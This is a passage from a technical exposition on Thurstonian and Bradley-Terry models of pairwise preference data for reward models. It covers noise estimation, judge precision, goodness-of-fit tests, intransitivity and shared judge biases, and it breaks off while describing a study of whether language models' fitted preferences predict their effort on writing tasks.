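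Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate noise to each of 500 options, which gives the model 998 free parameters. With so many parameters, it is sensible to estimate log σ for each option and give it a normal prior centred on a common value. An option's estimated noise then differs much from the others only if its comparisons provide strong evidence for the difference. Where several combinations of parameters fit the data equally well, the prior determines which is chosen.

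### Reward models that output a mean and a variance

A neural reward model can learn the noise in the same way as it learns the reward. The network gets a second output, which a function such as softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), turns into a positive variance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, introduced this kind of model for RLHF. If A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one, the loss is

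−log Φ((rA − rB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

where the network computes all four numbers from the text of the answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the model to detect hidden context, their term for unrecorded influences on a choice, such as who the judge was. In a synthetic test, the options were numbers, and hidden context affected the choices only for numbers above 0.8. The model correctly estimated a high variance for those numbers.

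When the variance is learned, the network can also lower its loss without correcting its rewards. Suppose the chosen answer's reward is 1 below the rejected one's. With s = 1 the loss is 1.84, and raising s to 4 lowers it to 0.91 with the same rewards. The gradient on the rewards has size q(u)/s, so it shrinks as the noise grows. A high fitted variance may therefore mean that judges disagree about an answer, or that the network never learned what they like about it.

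Models that give each answer its own variance treat disagreement as a property of the answer, though it often comes from differences between judges. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that these models average over the hidden context separately for each option, so they can't represent an annotator whose tastes persist from one option to the next. Suppose half the judges hate jokes, so the model gives each of two joke drafts noise with a standard deviation of 2, but everyone agrees that the second draft is better by 0.5. The model predicts that judges will choose the second draft 57 per cent of the time, when in fact nearly all of them will.

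A normal curve also poorly describes an answer that people either love or hate. If half the judges rate an answer 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of beating an answer that everyone rates 3, and the same chance of beating one that everyone rates 8. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put those chances at 76 and 24 per cent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by having a language model give a probability to each whole-number rating, so the distribution can have two peaks. To find the probability that A beats B, the probability of each possible rating for A is multiplied by the probability that B's rating is lower, and the results are added up.

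*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also learns reward distributions from comparisons alone. It measures uncertainty with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when two distributions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Shifting two normal distributions by the same amount or stretching them by the same factor doesn't change the coefficient, so it doesn't depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero and unit. In policy training, subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward let the policy improve for more steps before its test performance fell than it did with a Bradley-Terry reward. The penalized reward also gave the highest win rate of the methods compared.

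The paper reports that its uncertainty measure identifies both inconsistent labels and answers unlike the training data. Only the first follows from the likelihood. No comparison constrains the variance of an unfamiliar answer, so whether that variance is high depends on how the network extrapolates. The Gaussian process in the previous section handles this more cleanly because it separates uncertainty about the reward (v) from the judge's noise (s²).

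### Two thresholds per answer

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, by Shuxing Fang and colleagues, proves that the zero and unit of the reward scale remain arbitrary, as in Case V, when each answer has its own variance. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the reward differences unchanged. Multiplying every reward and every σ by the same positive number leaves the standardised margins unchanged, so a network can fit the choices equally well with a σ of 1 or 10 for the same answer. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the arbitrary unit only because it fixes the noise in advance.

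Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each answer on its own: is its perceived value above a low threshold τ1, and is it above a higher threshold τ2? If q1 and q2 are the probabilities of passing, and z1 and z2 are the corresponding normal quantiles, then

r − τ1 = σz1 and r − τ2 = σz2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives σ = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2), and either equation then gives r. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer passes them with probabilities 0.90 and 0.30. The quantiles are 1.28 and −0.52, so σ = 2/1.81 = 1.11 and r = −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 = 0.42. A single threshold isn't enough, because a high pass rate could come from a high reward or from small noise around a reward just above the threshold.

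In practice nobody observes pass rates for each answer. Each answer gets a single grade (below both thresholds, between them or above both), and the network pools the grades of similar answers. Training minimises the usual comparison loss plus the weighted negative log-probability of the observed grade, with a weight of 0.1 for the language models. The thresholds shouldn't be so close together that the two questions are nearly the same, or so extreme that almost every answer gets the same grade. Fang and colleagues also bound the error in both functions. The bound depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so adding comparisons doesn't tighten it when there are fewer grades than comparisons.

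The first test of the method used simulated data, with 10,000 training comparisons and known rewards and noises. The model with thresholds recovered both the rewards and the noises more accurately than the plain Gaussian model, even when the experimenters changed 40 per cent of the grades at random.

### Results with language models

Fang and colleagues then trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets in which judges disagree. In PersonalLLM, the judges are ten other reward models. Every model in the table below was trained on the share of judges who preferred each answer. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The last column shows the best of three versions, which got their grades from different sources.

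| Training data | Network size | Bradley-Terry | Plain Gaussian | Two thresholds, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
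| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

The plain Gaussian model beats Bradley-Terry in four rows and loses in the other four, so learning a variance from comparisons alone brings no consistent gain. Adding thresholds helps in every row, by 0.4 to 22 points. The largest gains are on MultiPref, the smallest dataset with about 8,000 comparisons, where the smallest Bradley-Terry model did worse than a coin toss. Picking the best of three versions after the fact slightly overstates the method's performance, and its lead also depends on the baseline. With the 3-billion-parameter network, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes scored 75.9 per cent, which reduces the lead from ten points to six.

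On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the differences are much smaller. In the runs with the smallest and largest networks, the best version with thresholds beat Bradley-Terry by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

For the policy experiments, Fang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. They scored answers with a separate 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, so the results don't show whether people would prefer those answers. When they used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, the answers picked by the versions with thresholds got the highest gold scores. Those versions also stayed stable when the researchers trained a policy against them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain Gaussian model, despite its learned variance, deteriorated quickly as the policy learned to exploit its errors, as did the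 Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes.

The fitted noise became more useful when some of it was subtracted from the reward. Answers were ranked by a quantile of the fitted distribution, r + Φ⁻¹(q)σ, instead of by the mean, r. At q = 0.1 this is r − 1.28σ, so an answer with a mean of 1.0 and a noise of 1.5 scores −0.92 and ranks below one with a mean of 0.8 and a noise of 0.4, which scores 0.29. Lower quantiles gave better gold scores, probably because the top scorer among 64 answers is often one that the reward model has overrated, and such errors are more common where the fitted noise is high. A drawback is that the penalty also counts against an answer that most people like but a minority strongly dislike.

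### Identification or extra labels?

Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to identification, but their own proof suggests that it can't explain the gains on RewardBench. Shifting all the rewards, or rescaling them together with the noises, never changes which of two answers has the higher reward, so a model with an arbitrary zero and unit is exactly as accurate as one with the correct zero and unit. An analyst could also remove the ambiguity without new data, by setting the average reward to zero and the average variance to one.

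Identification could still matter for policy training. When judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the proof applies to each prompt separately, so each prompt can have its own unit as well as its own zero. With a fixed penalty λ, training then changes the policy more on prompts whose unit happens to make the rewards large. Thresholds that mean the same thing for every prompt would prevent this.

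The thresholds may also help resolve the tradeoff between reward and noise from the five-option example. In the plain Gaussian model, the fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, as expected if comparisons barely distinguish noise that rises with reward from equal noise. Adding the thresholds weakened this correlation. But the tradeoff barely affects the predicted choices, so resolving it can't raise accuracy by ten points either. It matters more for the quantile scores, which use the noise directly.

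The extra labels are a more plausible source of the gain, because they came from capable models. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model, and the other two from DeepSeek language models that rated each answer on six qualities. Fang and colleagues centred the scores and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. On RewardBench, Skywork scores 93.1 per cent and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1 and 81.7. A network that learns from 8,000 human comparisons and Skywork's grade for every answer has more information than one that learns from the comparisons alone. On HelpSteer3, the 3-billion-parameter network that used grades from the weakest judge scored 83.8 per cent, two points above that judge, so it wasn't simply copying the grades.

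To the extent that σ comes from the grades, it measures how hard Skywork's score is to predict. The proof assumes that a grade and a choice reflect the same noisy perception, but Skywork's score is a fixed function of the text. A network that learned this function perfectly could predict every grade with certainty, and the grades would then push σ towards zero however much people disagreed.

None of the baselines received the grades, so the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Two more runs would help. One would train a Bradley-Terry model on the same comparisons and grades, with thresholds but fixed noise. If it matched the full model, the gain would come from the grades. The other would train the plain Gaussian model without grades, with its zero and unit fixed by convention.

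The nearest evidence is mixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares its models with and without training on grades of good, normal and bad. Across four network sizes, the grades changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points. Accuracy on RewardBench fell at every size, by up to 2.4 points, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose by up to 1.0. So grades don't always help, but these models already scored 88 to 91 per cent on RewardBench without them and had less to learn than Fang's small networks. The paper also reports an average without RewardBench because of known data contamination, which is a reason to treat Skywork's 93.1 per cent with caution.

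### Judges with their own precision

Noise that varies between judges is easier to estimate than noise that varies between options, provided the judges share the same rewards. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each judge a precision γ and divide the noise on every option by it. For Gaussian noise, the judge chooses A over B with probability

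Φ(γ(rA − rB)/√2).

Because the judges share the same rewards, one who chooses A over B 92 per cent of the time must be twice as precise as one who does so 76 per cent of the time. This ratio should be the same for every other pair, so many pairs can be used to estimate it. The analyst still has to fix the unit, for instance by setting the average precision to 1.

The model gives more weight to careful judges, because their comparisons carry more information. A judge's precision can also be negative, for example if she misreads the instructions and picks the worse option 84 per cent of the time. Once the model reverses her answers, they are as informative as those of a judge who picks the better option 84 per cent of the time.

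To fit the model, Jin and colleagues start with equal rewards and a precision of 1 for every judge, then repeat three steps.

1. Move the rewards a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, holding the precisions fixed.
2. Subtract the average reward from each reward, so that they sum to zero.
3. Move the precisions a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, holding the rewards fixed.

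The loss is convex in the rewards alone and in the precisions alone, but not in both together, so the result can depend on the starting point. For example, reversing the sign of every reward and every precision gives the same loss but the opposite ranking. Starting with positive precisions assumes that most judges are trustworthy. Jin and colleagues prove that if the starting point is close enough to the true values, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until only sampling error remains.

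They tested the method on nine simulated judges, who each made about 150 comparisons among 20 items with rewards between 0 and 1. The scores below are Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows a rival model, based on work by Chen and colleagues in 2013, in which judges have equal noise but each has her own probability of reversing an answer.

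| Judges | Case V | Own precision | Own reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine with γ = 2.5 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Three with γ = 10, six with γ = 0.25 | 0.809 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| The same, but a third of them adversarial | 0.514 | 0.938 | 0.942 |

Estimating judges' precisions does almost no harm when the judges are alike and helps a great deal when they aren't. The reversal model, in which a judge reverses a fraction of her answers, does equally well here, but the two models differ on easy comparisons. Suppose a judge picks the better of two options 69 per cent of the time when the gap between them is 1. If her difference noise is 2, she'll be right 98 per cent of the time when the gap is 4. If her difference noise is 1 and she reverses 22 per cent of her answers, she'll be right only 78 per cent of the time. Giving each judge a few very easy comparisons would therefore show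 which model fits her better.

With half as many comparisons and a third of the judges adversarial, the fit could become unstable. When the better judges had a precision of only 2.5, tau averaged 0.636 with a standard deviation of 0.28 between runs, probably because the method sometimes gave too much weight to the wrong judges.

The gains on real data were much smaller. In one dataset, 624 crowd workers made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of English texts. At the best regularisation setting for each model, tau was 0.373 with a separate precision for each worker and 0.345 with Case V. In the other, 199 workers compared the populations of 15 countries, and tau rose from 0.752 to 0.771, which amounts to ordering one more of the 105 pairs of countries correctly. Each worker saw only 16 pairs, too few to estimate a precision well. Even if the rewards were known and every gap were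 1, the estimated relative precision of a judge with a difference noise of 1 would have a standard error of nearly 0.4, when the true value is 1.

Questions about populations and reading levels have more or less correct answers, so a judge who disagrees with the others is probably wrong, but the same is not true of preferences. Simpson and Gurevych object that methods of this kind treat differences between people as labelling errors when they often reflect stable tastes for particular items. Suppose 70 judges always prefer formal answers and 30 always prefer informal ones. The fit gives the 30 a negative precision, so each of their votes for an informal answer counts as evidence for formal answers. If the analyst allows only positive precisions, their votes have almost no effect on the fit.

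Simpson and Gurevych instead give each judge her own reward for each item. This reward is the sum of a consensus reward and several shared tastes, each weighted for that judge. One taste might be a ranking of science fiction novels, which matters a lot to some readers and not at all to others. They report that modelling individual tastes also improves predictions of the consensus. For preference data, a separate precision for each judge is therefore safest as a check for careless annotators, and should ideally be estimated from comparisons with a clear right answer.

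### Judges who correct for their own noise

So far the judge has acted on whatever she perceives, as if she didn't know her perception was noisy. The economists Paulo Natenzon and Michael Woodford have studied judges who know this and correct for it. If an answer looks brilliant but the judge barely understood it, she should suspect it isn't as good as it looks.

Suppose she believes that rewards in general follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². She perceives option A as vA, with noise σA. Her best estimate of its reward is a weighted average of what she perceives and what she expected,

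wA vA + (1 − wA)m, where wA = τ²/(τ² + σA²).

The noisier the perception, the more she shrinks it towards m. She does the same for B and picks the larger estimate. The difference between the estimates is normal, with mean wA rA − wB rB + (wB − wA)m and variance wA²σA² + wB²σB². Therefore

P(A over B) = Φ((wA rA − wB rB + (wB − wA)m)/√(wA²σA² + wB²σB²)).

If the two options are equally noisy, their weights are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary Case V formula. We therefore can't tell from choices between equally noisy options whether the judge corrects for her noise.

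Unequal noise changes the predictions a lot. Let m = 0 and τ = 1, and let both options have a reward of 1. The judge sees A clearly, with a noise of 0.5, and B poorly, with a noise of 2. The weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, so her estimates average 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The variance of their difference is 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.32. She picks A with probability Φ(0.6/√0.32), or 86 per cent, whereas the ordinary model predicts 50 per cent.

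Her judgement is sound. If rewards really follow her prior, she picks the better of two such options 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a judge who takes her perceptions at face value. But she systematically undervalues good options that are difficult to assess. If B's reward is 2 and A's is still 1, she picks A 76 per cent of the time, and B would need a reward of 4 to be picked as often as A. The bias reverses for options that are worse than she expects. When both rewards are −1, she picks the unclear option 86 per cent of the time.

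For such a judge, adding a constant to every reward changes the choices, so Fang's proof no longer applies and the zero of the scale is meaningful relative to her expectations. An experimenter can test for this by making one of two equally good options harder to assess, for instance by allowing less time to read it. If the judge corrects for her noise, the clearer option should win more than half the time when both options are good and less than half the time when both are bad. The ordinary model predicts an even split in both cases.

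An analyst who fits the ordinary model to the choice between A and B, with the correct noises of 0.5 and 2, will infer from the 86 per cent that A's reward is 2.2 higher, although the rewards are equal. Using two thresholds per answer would not correct this if the same judge supplied the grades. Her estimates have a mean of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The thresholds would recover these values, and the model would predict her choices perfectly. But it would still rate A higher and treat the two answers as equally noisy, when they are equally good and B is harder to judge.

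## Testing whether the fitted model describes the choices

A model can predict a judge's choices perfectly and still get her rewards wrong, as with the judge who corrects for her own noise. Comparing a fitted model's predictions with the choices can therefore rule the model out, but can't confirm that its rewards are right. The comparison is still useful because many fitted models fail it.

### Held-out choices

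The basic check is to fit the model to some of the comparisons and score it on the rest, usually with the loss used in training. A model that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.69.

In the three-answer data, an analyst could hold out the 20 comparisons of A with C. Fitting the model to the other 40 comparisons puts A 0.777 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 78 per cent of the time. A actually won 17 of the 20 held-out comparisons, which gives the model's prediction a loss of 0.44. Predicting the observed share of 85 per cent would have given a loss of 0.42.

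The lowest achievable loss depends on how consistent the judges are. If they choose A over B 76 per cent of the time, no model can average below 0.55 on that pair. A high loss may mean a bad model or inconsistent judges, so comparing two models on the same choices is more informative than either loss alone. Accuracy, the share of choices in which the option with the higher reward won, is a cruder measure because a model that gives every winner a 51 per cent chance is as accurate as one that gives every winner 99 per cent.

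The result also depends on what the analyst holds out. If she holds out random comparisons and each pair appears many times, the training data still include every pair. Holding out whole pairs tests whether the reward gaps are additive, and holding out whole judges tests whether the model also fits the choices of new people.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if options with a predicted 75 per cent chance of winning win about 75 per cent of the time. To check this, the analyst groups the held-out comparisons by predicted probability. Suppose that in 400 of them the favourite has a predicted chance of winning close to 75 per cent. The favourites should win about 300, with a standard deviation of 9. If they win only 260, the model is overconfident.

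The slope from a probit regression of the held-out choices on the fitted margins summarises the same check in one number, and it should be 1. If the slope is 0.6, options predicted to win 75 per cent of the time win only about 66 per cent of the time, usually because the model has fitted noise in the training data. If favourites are chosen less often than predicted only when their predicted probability is close to 1, lapses are a more likely cause.

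A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If the order of the options is random, predicting that the first one wins 50 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated. Errors can also cancel within a group of predictions. A model might predict that the favourite wins 75 per cent of the time whether it is long or short, when the true figures are 90 for long favourites and 60 for short ones, so the check is worth repeating by length, topic and judge.

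### Residuals by pair

The next step is to look for the pairs the model gets wrong. A pair's standardised residual is the actual number of wins minus the predicted number, divided by √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons of that pair and p is the predicted share of wins. For the maximum likelihood fit to the three answers, the residuals are small.

| Pair | Wins out of 20 | Predicted wins | Standardised residual |
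|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 14.5 | −0.28 |
| B over C | 12 | 12.6 | −0.26 |
| A over C | 17 | 16.5 | 0.30 |

With more options, the pattern of residuals can suggest what is wrong with the model. If all of one option's shares are closer to 50 per cent than predicted, its noise is probably larger than the others'. If a single pair's share is further from 50 per cent than predicted, the two options may share features.

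Mosteller combined the residuals into one test. He first converted each share p into an angle, arcsin √p, because the variance of the angle is about 821/n in squared degrees whatever the true share. The statistic is

χ² = Σ(fitted angle − observed angle)²/(821/n),

where n is the number of comparisons per pair. With k options there are k(k − 1)/2 shares and k − 1 free rewards, which leaves (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. If the model is right and the comparisons are independent, χ² averages about that number.

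Mosteller illustrated the test with the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which each pair of the eight teams played about 22 games. χ² was 14.8 on 21 degrees of freedom, and a correct model would give a larger value more than 80 per cent of the time. The largest residual was for Philadelphia against St. Louis, where Philadelphia won 82 per cent of the games and the model predicted 65 per cent. That is a difference of 1.8 standard errors, which is unremarkable among 28 pairs.

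He noticed that baseball data usually fitted the model too well, and suspected that mixing home and away games was the cause. If a team wins 75 per cent of its home games against a rival and 25 per cent of its away games, its total number of wins varies less than it would with a 50 per cent chance in every game. Showing each pair equally often in both orders has the same effect when judges favour one position. In this design, χ² is zero for a judge who always picks the first option.

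### Why passing says little

For the 60 comparisons of three answers, χ² is 0.24 on one degree of freedom. If Case V were correct, χ² would be larger than this 62 per cent of the time, so the test gives no reason to reject it.

With three options, the test only checks whether the direct gap between A and C agrees with the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Here they differ by 0.26, with a standard error of 0.53, so χ² is (0.26/0.53)², or 0.24. To fail at the 5 per cent level, the model would need a χ² above 3.84, which requires a difference of about one unit. If C had beaten A 11 times out of 20, although A beat B and B beat C, χ² would be about 3.3 and the model would still pass.

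Mosteller considered three nearly equal options, with judges comparing each pair 48 times. He calculated that if one share is 12.5 percentage points away from the value the other two imply, the test rejects the model only 16 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, detecting this error 80 per cent of the time would take about 380 comparisons of each pair.

Having more options helps because it leaves more degrees of freedom, 153 in the case of Thurstone's nineteen crimes. But the test detects some errors much better than others. Mosteller expected it to detect options that differ along more than one dimension, and to be very poor at detecting non-normal noise, which he thought mattered little. He also warned that it can miss one unusually noisy option whose reward is close to the average. The joke apology to the flatmate is such an option. About 50 comparisons of each pair would usually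 expose it, but it would take about 180 if the three rewards were a quarter as far apart.

In a very large dataset, the test can reject a model for errors too small to matter in most uses of a reward model. With 59,000 comparisons of each of three nearly equal pairs, it would usually reject a model for an error of one percentage point in one share. The analyst should therefore look at the size of the residuals as well as at χ².

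### Cycles

Suppose most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No Thurstonian model with Gaussian noise can reproduce this cycle. The probability that A beats B is Φ((rA − rB)/s), where s is positive, so A wins more than half the time exactly when rA > rB. The noise variances and correlations affect only s, so they can change the size of a majority but not its direction. The cycle would therefore require rA > rB, rB > rC and rC > rA, which is impossible.

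If each majority is 60 per cent, the best Case V fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, because each option wins 60 per cent against one rival and 40 per cent against the other, or half overall. With 20 comparisons per pair, χ² is 2.4, too small to reject the model. With 100 per pair, it is 12, a value that data from a correct model would exceed about once in 2,000 experiments. Allowing unequal or correlated noise improves the fit slightly, but the model still can't predict the correct majority for all three pairs.

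The result depends on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose the judge perceives A as worth 2, 4 or 9, B as worth 1, 6 or 8, and C as worth 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

Strong stochastic transitivity, which the near-duplicate emails violated, has two weaker forms. Cattelan defines all three for options A, B and C, where A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time.

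| Property | How often A must beat C | Thurstonian models that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | All |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the smaller of the two shares | All with one jointly normal noise per option |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the two shares | Case V |

The moderate property holds because the standard deviation of a difference satisfies the triangle inequality, so sAC is at most sAB + sBC. If A's reward exceeds B's by x and B's exceeds C's by y, the margin of A over C is at least (x + y)/(sAB + sBC), which lies between x/sAB and y/sBC. A violation of the strong property is therefore evidence against Case V only, and unequal or correlated noise may explain it. A violation of the weak property is evidence against all the models.

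Chance produces many apparent violations of transitivity. If three options are equally good and judges compare each pair 21 times, the observed majorities form a cycle in a quarter of experiments.

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known evidence that one person's preferences can cycle. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. The chances look almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so a person may choose the bigger prize, but she may choose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session and selected eight whose answers suggested this pattern. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He concluded that most of them violated weak stochastic transitivity.

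Iverson and Falmagne re-analysed Tversky's data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and pointed out that his test statistic does not follow the usual chi-square distribution when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students showed a significant violation. Since Tversky had chosen both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, one violation is weak evidence that cycles are common.

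Pooled data can contain cycles even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then 67 per cent prefer A to B, 67 per cent prefer B to C, and 67 per cent prefer C to A. A Case V fit gives the three answers equal rewards, and a developer might conclude that they are interchangeable even though every judge has a clear favourite.

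### Several answers from one judge

Standard errors that assume independent comparisons are too small when each judge compares many pairs, because the same tastes affect all of her answers. For example, a student who loves London will choose it over all five other universities, and these five choices are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

The error is largest when every judge has a fixed ranking and compares every pair once. If the k options are also equally good on average, the true standard error of a reward gap is √((k + 1)/3) times the reported one. The true standard error is 15 per cent larger for three options, 53 per cent larger for six, and 2.6 times as large for nineteen.

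*Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Bock, 1958) pointed out that the same dependence makes the chi-square test too lenient. Suppose a judge's taste adds 0.3 to A's lead over B and 0.2 to B's lead over C. It then adds 0.5 to A's lead over C, so that lead still agrees with the sum of the other two. Differences in taste therefore add nothing to the conflict that the test measures, but the formula for its variance assumes that they do. With three equally good options and judges with fixed rankings, χ² averages a third of what it should, and a correct model fails less than once in 1,000 experiments instead of once in 20. Bock derived limits on this effect that allow a valid test in some cases.

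One remedy is to include in the model the characteristics that shape a judge's taste. When Cattelan allowed for ties in the Vienna data, the model predicted that 61 per cent of students would choose London over Paris and 28 per cent would choose Paris. She then added each student's languages and main subject, and features of the universities. For a management student with good English and French, the prediction was 46 per cent for London and 41 per cent for Paris.

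Recorded characteristics never explain all of a judge's taste. Another approach gives each judge her own reward for every option, drawn from a joint normal distribution around the group's average, and adds fresh noise to each comparison. The likelihood of one student's answers to 15 pairs is then a 15-dimensional integral, and fitting the Vienna data requires 303 of them. Cattelan avoids these integrals with a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of every two answers by the same judge. She computes the standard errors by treating judges, rather than answers, as independent.

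Cattelan tested this method on simulated data with four options and 100 judges. In the harder of two set-ups, its average estimates were off by up to 16 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a common three-stage method that also uses only one or two answers at a time. A few very large estimates distorted the averages, so typical errors were smaller.

In the Vienna data, allowing for taste left the ranking of the universities unchanged but made the scores less certain. London's lead over Stockholm went from 0.998 (standard error 0.043) to 1.346 (standard error 0.087). Because the unit of the scale also changed, the leads should be compared relative to their standard errors, and on that measure the lead fell from 23 standard errors to 15. Relative to the scores, the standard errors of the five universities grew by between 41 and 77 per cent, which is close to the 53 per cent for fixed rankings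 of six options. A bootstrap that resamples whole judges corrects the standard errors without a model of taste.

Testing the fit of such a model is harder. A χ² test can compare the number of judges who gave each complete set of answers with the number the model predicts, but six options allow 32,768 sets. With 303 students as judges, nearly all the counts are zero, and the χ² statistic no longer follows its usual distribution. Maydeu-Olivares (2001), in *Limited Information Estimation and Testing of Thurstonian Models for Paired Comparison Data*, proposed a statistic that uses only the share of judges who prefer the first option in each pair and the share who do so in both of every two pairs. For six options, that makes 120 numbers.

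As Cattelan notes, statistics of this kind assume that every judge completes every comparison. Annotators of chatbot answers rarely do. A developer can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted model, with the same judges seeing the same pairs, and refit the model to each one. If the model fits the real data worse than it fits nearly all the simulated datasets, the model is wrong. This takes a lot of computing but works for any design.

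### Errors that more data cannot remove

Some errors affect all the judges in the same direction. Suppose a confidently worded wrong answer is compared with a hesitantly worded correct one, and 80 per cent of judges choose the wrong answer because they can't check the facts. The fitted lead of the wrong answer is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.32 after 20 comparisons and 0.03 after 2,000. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to what it would be if the judges knew the facts.

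None of the checks above can detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an option by the same amount b, they choose exactly as they would if its reward were r + b. The residuals are small, the predictions are calibrated and the held-out loss is as low as it can be. Finding b requires information from outside the comparisons, such as questions with known answers or judges with more time and expertise. An experimenter can also measure the bias by changing only the feature suspected of causing it. If she rewrites an answer in a more confident tone without changing its content, and judges prefer the new version 70 per cent of the time, the tone alone adds 0.52 to the fitted reward.

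More data shrinks the standard errors even when the model has the wrong form. Maximum likelihood then converges to the rewards whose predicted choice shares are closest to the true ones, and the standard errors measure only how precisely those rewards are estimated. Suppose judges choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. With 2,000 comparisons of each pair, the fitted model would give all three options equal rewards, with a standard error of 0.02 on each gap, although the judges are not indifferent between any two of the options.

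Judges may also weigh something other than what the model assumes. Models of choices between clips of behaviour usually assume that judges compare the clips' total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption with a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. They taught participants the rewards in dollars. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

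Their alternative to summed reward is regret, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best ones available. In this game, regret is the best total the van could earn from the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward it collects during the clip and the best total it could still earn from where the clip ends. Suppose two clips start five steps from the destination and each step costs 1. In the first, the van drives three steps towards the destination, and in the second, three steps away. The summed reward is −3 for both clips, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second, because the second van has wasted three steps and needs three more to get back.

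Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, with a held-out loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. The test is unusually clean because Knox and colleagues had set the rewards, and each model had only a scale factor to estimate. Both models used the logistic link, but the question of what judges compare arises with Φ too. A loss of 0.57 leaves much of the variation in the choices unexplained. Some of it is probably noise, since they designed the game so that the best route was hard to see.

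The researchers also learned a reward function from the choices under each assumption and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 choices or more, both assumptions led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret assumption did so more often. If anything, the test favours summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help that model. Without the second round, its policies did worse than driving at random.

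A summed-reward model can predict every choice correctly and still produce the wrong behaviour. When two clips have the same length, adding 2 to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and changes no predicted choice. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. As Knox and colleagues point out, this can happen in any task where the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. The developer can discover the problem only by looking at what the policy does.

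### Predicting more than forced choices

Held-out comparisons show whether a fitted model predicts more comparisons of the same kind. People often want to use the fitted rewards to measure other things, such as what a person or a language model is motivated to bring about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether rewards fitted to language models' choices also measure what the models are motivated to bring about.

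One study asked seven language models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. It fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices in each area, using the procedure from Mazeika and colleagues, and held out 5 per cent of the pairs. The fitted models predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. The fitted rewards also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

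The researchers then gave the same language models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

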